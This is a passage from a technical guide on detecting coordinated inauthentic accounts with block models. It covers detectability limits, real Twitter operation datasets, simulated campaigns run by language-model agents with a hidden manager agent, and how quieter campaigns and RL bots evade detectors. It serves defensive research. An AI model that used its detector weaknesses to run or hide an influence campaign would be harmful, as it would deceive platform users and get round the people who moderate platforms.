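| 3 | 3.5 | above 79% | below 21% |
| 10 | 6.3 | above 66% | below 34% |
| 100 | 20 | above 55% | below 45% |

The formula uses the absolute value of the gap, so its sign doesn't matter. Two groups that avoid internal links are as detectable as two that favour them, provided the method can represent both patterns. Collecting more data helps because, as the table shows, accounts with three edges each need a much starker pattern than accounts with 100.

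With more groups, the limit has two stages. *Information-theoretic thresholds for community detection in sparse networks* (2016) proves that below a certain average degree, no algorithm can label accounts better than chance or even distinguish the graph from a random one. Above that level, there can be a range where detection is possible in principle, but only with a search whose running time grows exponentially with the size of the graph. This range exists for five or more disassortative groups and for 11 or more assortative ones. The 2011 work also describes a "hard" range and conjectures that no fast algorithm exists for it. A failed search in that range could mean that the groups exist but are impractical to find.

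These limits matter when comparing algorithms. *Community detection in networks: A user guide* (Fortunato and Hric, 2016) gives a version of the formula for several equal groups. For the common test of 128 nodes in four groups, with an average degree of 16, the formula puts the limit at nine links per node outside the group. Louvain's 67% accuracy was measured at eight links, close to the point where every method fails. In a graph of 128 nodes, accuracy declines gradually and has no sharp threshold, so the analyst should expect the same in planted tests. *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks* (2011) recommends judging an algorithm against the theoretical optimum on such graphs. Peixoto observed that many published comparisons had ignored these limits.

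The formula doesn't apply to small groups of coordinated accounts. It assumes a graph that grows without limit and is split into two equal halves, and ten amplifiers would be a vanishing share of such a graph. It also assumes that the only clue is a slight preference spread across half of all accounts, but amplifiers concentrate their edges on a few targets, which is a much stronger clue. In the example above, an account with 12 edges would have 0.6 edges to the targets on average by chance, while each amplifier has ten.

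General guarantees for block models don't help with small groups either. *Stochastic blockmodels with growing number of classes* (Choi, Wolfe and Airoldi, 2010) proves that the share of misplaced accounts shrinks to zero as the graph grows, if the number of groups grows no faster than the square root of the number of accounts and the average degree also increases. For 100,000 accounts, the square root is about 316, and 316 groups would have an average of about 316 members each. Even where the guarantee applies, it covers the share of all accounts, so a method could misplace all ten amplifiers among 100,000 accounts and still place 99.99% of accounts correctly.

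### Operations that Twitter exposed

Planted groups follow a pattern the analyst made up, so the next test should use real operations. Twitter published more than 141 datasets on operations from 21 countries, according to *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023). Seckin and colleagues matched 26 of these operations with comparison accounts that used the same hashtags.

The operations range from five accounts to 3,658, and eight have 60 or fewer, so the collection suits a test of small groups. They also behaved very differently:

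| Operation | Accounts | Posts | Reposts | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 455 | 21,385 | 52% | 32% |
| Iran 1 | 660 | 1.1 million | 21% | 30% |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,658 | 1.3 million | 49% | 7% |
| Cuba | 503 | 4.8 million | 70% | 3% |
| Venezuela 1 | 578 | 985,000 | 0.1% | 5 replies in total |

Thailand and Iran 1 are well suited to testing whether an SBM finds accounts that reply to outsiders. Venezuela 1 has almost no reply graph, but its posts contained about 1.6 million links. The null-model tests of shared content did best on Venezuela 1 and worst on Iran 6, so the analyst should report results for each operation separately.

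Some of the 26 operations belong to the same campaign. Seckin and colleagues list four sets that researchers could merge: Iran 2, 3 and 4; China 1 and 2; Russia 1 and 4; and Venezuela 1 and 2. An analyst who sets a threshold using Iran 2 and then tests it on Iran 3 has not tested it on an unseen operation. Holding out all of one country's operations at a time avoids this problem. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* instead combines all of a country's operations with ordinary users, because an analyst who studies real discussions may encounter several campaigns at once.

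The comparison accounts may not all be innocent. Seckin and colleagues give the example of an operation that used the hashtag #crypto, which could bring cryptocurrency spammers into the comparison group. A detector that correctly found them would then appear to have made mistakes, so a reviewer should read a sample of the apparent false alarms. The matching also fails for operation accounts that never used hashtags, since they have no real counterparts.

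Accounts that the activity filters remove should count as misses, because an operator's quiet accounts are still part of the operation.

Precision also needs adjusting for the base rate, because operation accounts are far more common in these datasets than on a platform. If a detector caught 80% of operation accounts and wrongly flagged 1% of other accounts, 97% of its flags would be correct on the Emirati data, where 26% of accounts belong to the operation. If the share were 0.3%, only 19% of its flags would be correct.

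All of these records end by 2020, before language models could run accounts. The datasets can show whether a detector finds coordination by people and scripts, and which patterns it misses, but not whether agents coordinate in the same ways.

### Simulated campaigns

In a simulation, we know for certain which AI-operated accounts belong to the coordinated network. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a platform on which language-model agents play both the public and the campaign. The campaign accounts post, comment and follow in phases, from studying the audience to amplifying and adapting a message. A manager agent that never posts gives them private instructions.

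Each main experiment had 13 pairs of runs. One run in each pair had 10,000 simulated civilians, and the other had the same civilians plus 1,000 campaign accounts. The researchers also ran 100,000 civilians with 10,000 campaign accounts to show that the system works at that scale. They measured the campaign's effect as the change in the civilians' simulated beliefs, on a scale from 0 to 10, minus the change in the run without the campaign. Support for eating insects and trust in Russia each rose by about 0.13, and trust in public institutions fell by 0.34. These shifts follow from update rules that the researchers chose and from another model's ratings of each post, so they are not estimates of how persuasive a real campaign would be.

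Olejnik and colleagues did not test a detector, but their paired design would suit such a test. Any group that a detector flags as a campaign in the run without campaign accounts is a false alarm, and the run that adds a campaign to the same population shows what the detector misses. The absolute figures would be less informative, because campaign accounts make up 9% of all accounts in the main experiments, far more than an analyst would expect in most real data. The platform's score for coordinated posting was also 1.0 in every reported campaign run, so these campaigns may be unusually easy to find.

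Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested detectors in *TeleTwin*. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels about the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Iran and Israel, then inserted campaigns written by a language model about invented organisations or vague rumours. Each campaign used five, ten or 20 channels, which otherwise published ordinary posts in the style of a real channel.

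The five detectors looked for identical text, shared links, simultaneous posting, similar wording and similar meaning. Each of the first three worked only against campaigns that left the trace it looked for. The detector for identical text was perfect on copied posts but no better than chance once each channel wrote its own version. Comparing meaning worked much better, separating the campaign channels perfectly or almost perfectly in every campaign where each channel posted its message four times a day, including campaigns that mixed English and Russian.

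The researchers also built an artificial copy of the Telegram network, in which a language model played 100 channels based on real ones. The news came from the real posts of 20 state-linked channels. All the detectors failed. The meaning detector had found one campaign perfectly in the real data, but its AUC for that campaign was about 0.6 in the copy. At a threshold that caught 80% of the campaign channels, it also flagged more than half of the 120 innocent ones. The median innocent channel's score for similarity to other channels was about 40 times higher than in the real data. All the agents ran on the same model and reacted to the same news, so even the innocent channels looked coordinated.

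The simulated network's graph was also unrealistic. It had 1,484 distinct links between channels that forwarded one another's posts, compared with 679 in the real network, and only 22% of the links in the two networks matched. Messages forwarded by at least four channels made up about three times as large a share of all forwarded messages as in the real network. An SBM fitted to the simulated network would therefore learn from a different background than the real one.

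None of the five detectors is a block model, and Telegram channels broadcast to subscribers instead of replying to one another, so the scores do not carry over to reply graphs. An analyst can still use the same method by having agents generate a campaign and inserting it into real data, which keeps the background realistic. If the background must be simulated, the analyst should first compare its triangles, degrees and shared targets with those of a real graph.

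### Whether the model fits the graph

Real conversations violate the SBM's assumption of independent edges. If A replies to B and C joins in, edges often form between all three, making a triangle. Eight friends who argue every evening can produce so many triangles that the model may only be able to describe them as a block with a high internal edge rate. A small dense block is therefore weak evidence of coordination until the analyst has ruled out an ordinary conversation.

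A posterior predictive check shows how much such violations matter. The analyst uses the fitted model to generate many artificial graphs and compares them with the real one on chosen properties, such as the number of triangles or the typical distance between accounts. If the real value of a property lies far outside the range in the artificial graphs, the model does not capture that property.

Vaca-Ramírez and Peixoto (2022), in *Systematic assessment of the quality of fit of the stochastic block model*, tested how well the SBM fits 275 networks from many fields. It described most of them accurately, though not in every respect. It could often reproduce large numbers of triangles, contrary to what researchers had widely assumed. It did worst on networks with long distances between nodes, where a random walk takes a long time to reach every part. Most large social graphs have short distances,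 which is encouraging, but strict filtering can leave a co-action graph with long chains.

A good match on triangles does not show what produced them, because the model may have reproduced them with small blocks that correspond to conversations. The check tests how well the model describes the graph but does not explain why any block exists. The analyst should also compare a property more closely related to coordination, such as the number of account pairs that share at least five targets. If the real graph has far more such pairs than the artificial ones, the blocks do not account for all the overlap.

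Formal tests give a p-value instead. *A goodness-of-fit test for stochastic block models* (2014) tests whether a given number of blocks is enough to describe a graph. *Exact conditional goodness-of-fit tests for the mixed membership stochastic block model* (2025) covers models in which a node can play several roles. Its test rejected a three-group model of Sampson's network of relations among monks, a standard small example, in 95% of 300 repetitions, and changing the number of groups did not fix the poor fit.

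In a graph with a million edges, a formal test would probably reject any block model, because even trivial departures from the model become statistically significant. The size of the mismatch is more useful at that scale. Neither check should replace the description length for choosing the number of blocks.

### Too many groups or too few

Comparisons on real networks support the earlier warning that modularity maximisation finds groups in noise. In *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and Clauset (2018) ran 16 methods on 572 networks, 22% of them social. Modularity maximisation and a few similar methods typically found two to three times as many groups as the other methods.

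To see whether the additional groups were useful, the researchers removed some of each network's edges at random, ran 11 of the methods on the rest, and gave them two tasks. In link prediction, a method had to distinguish the removed edges from pairs that never had an edge. In link description, it had to distinguish the edges it had been given from pairs without one. A method that describes well but predicts badly has fitted noise:

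| Method | Predicting removed edges | Describing given edges | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity maximisation (Louvain) | Poor | Good | Overfits |
| Modularity with Newman's updated γ | Poor | Good | Overfits |
| Simple SBM, shortest description | Good | Poor | Underfits |
| Degree-corrected SBM, shortest description | Very good | Moderate | Fits well |

The degree-corrected SBM had the best average prediction score for nearly every share of removed edges. It did not win on every network, and each method was best or nearly best on some. Almost all the methods did about equally well on social networks. Ghasemian and colleagues suspect this is because many social networks have simple assortative groups. These similar results weaken the case for the SBM as a general tool for social data, but they matter less for finding amplifiers, because misplacing ten accounts hardly changes average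 prediction over a whole graph. The researchers also ignored the direction and weight of edges and left out nested models.

An analyst can run the same test on a reply graph by hiding 10% of the edges, fitting both methods to the rest, and comparing how well they predict the hidden edges. Repeating the comparison on only the hidden edges of frequently attacked accounts would show whether any advantage the SBM has is in the part of the graph that contains the amplifiers.

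Kawamoto and Kabashima (2018), in *Comparative analysis on the selection of the number of clusters*, argue that finding too few groups is often safer than finding too many, because too few only gives a coarser picture, while too many means inventing small groups that do not exist. This makes sense for an analyst whose flags can lead to suspensions. But if the merged groups are amplifiers and their targets, harassed people end up in the same group as their harassers, so the analyst should still examine large or mixed blocks before clearing them.

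### When coordinated accounts behave like ordinary ones

Coordinated accounts leave a weaker pattern when they behave more like ordinary users, and the analyst should measure how much this reduces detection. In a test with a planted group, the analyst replaces a growing share of the group's coordinated activity with activity copied from ordinary accounts and records recall and precision at each step. The share at which the detector starts to recover less than half the group describes its performance as much as its score on obvious groups does.

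TeleTwin shows how steeply precision can fall when a campaign posts less often. When each channel posted a vague message once a day instead of four times, the meaning detector's AUC was still 0.94 if the channels paraphrased the message and 0.87 if each put it in its own voice. But the ten most suspicious channels included on average only one campaign channel in the first case and 0.3 in the second. The rest were innocent channels that resembled each other. Analysts review the top of the list, so precision there matters more than AUC.

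False alarms were also uneven across communities. At a threshold that caught 80% of the campaign channels using their own voices, the detector flagged 17% of innocent channels overall, including 30% of those devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Some of these groups are small, so the rates are uncertain. Communities that relay the same sources looked most like a campaign. A detector tuned for quieter campaigns would therefore wrongly flag some political communities much more often than others, so an analyst should report false alarms for each community separately.

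Successful campaigns cause another kind of error, in which the detector flags innocent accounts that have picked up the message. In the artificial Telegram network, between 10 and 15 innocent channels per run repeated the campaign's message in their own words after some of them had seen it in their feeds. The detector wrongly flagged several of these channels. In a reply graph, real people who join an attack on a journalist would likewise gain some of the same edges as the amplifiers. Tracking the block over time may help separate the accounts that started the attack from those that joined it.

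Human reports can help find accounts that a detector misses. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, used data from a five-day experiment on a private platform, where 80 automated accounts had learned to spread a message while avoiding a detector. Of 225 recruits, 86 took an active part and could report suspicious accounts. Combining their reports with the predictions of AI detectors worked better than using either alone. Native English speakers scored 0.52 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while others scored 0.15. La Gatta and colleagues suggest that the native speakers may have known more about the American policies under discussion. A platform that relies on reviewers should therefore choose people who know the language and the local politics.

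Publishing the details of a loss curve could help operators avoid detection. Antonakaki and Ioannidis released their detectors, labels and evaluation code, but withheld the campaign texts and prompts. An analyst could likewise publish the smallest detectable group size and the error rates for each community while keeping the exact thresholds private. Any change to the filters, time windows or kinds of edges requires new planted tests, because it can change the smallest group that the detector finds.
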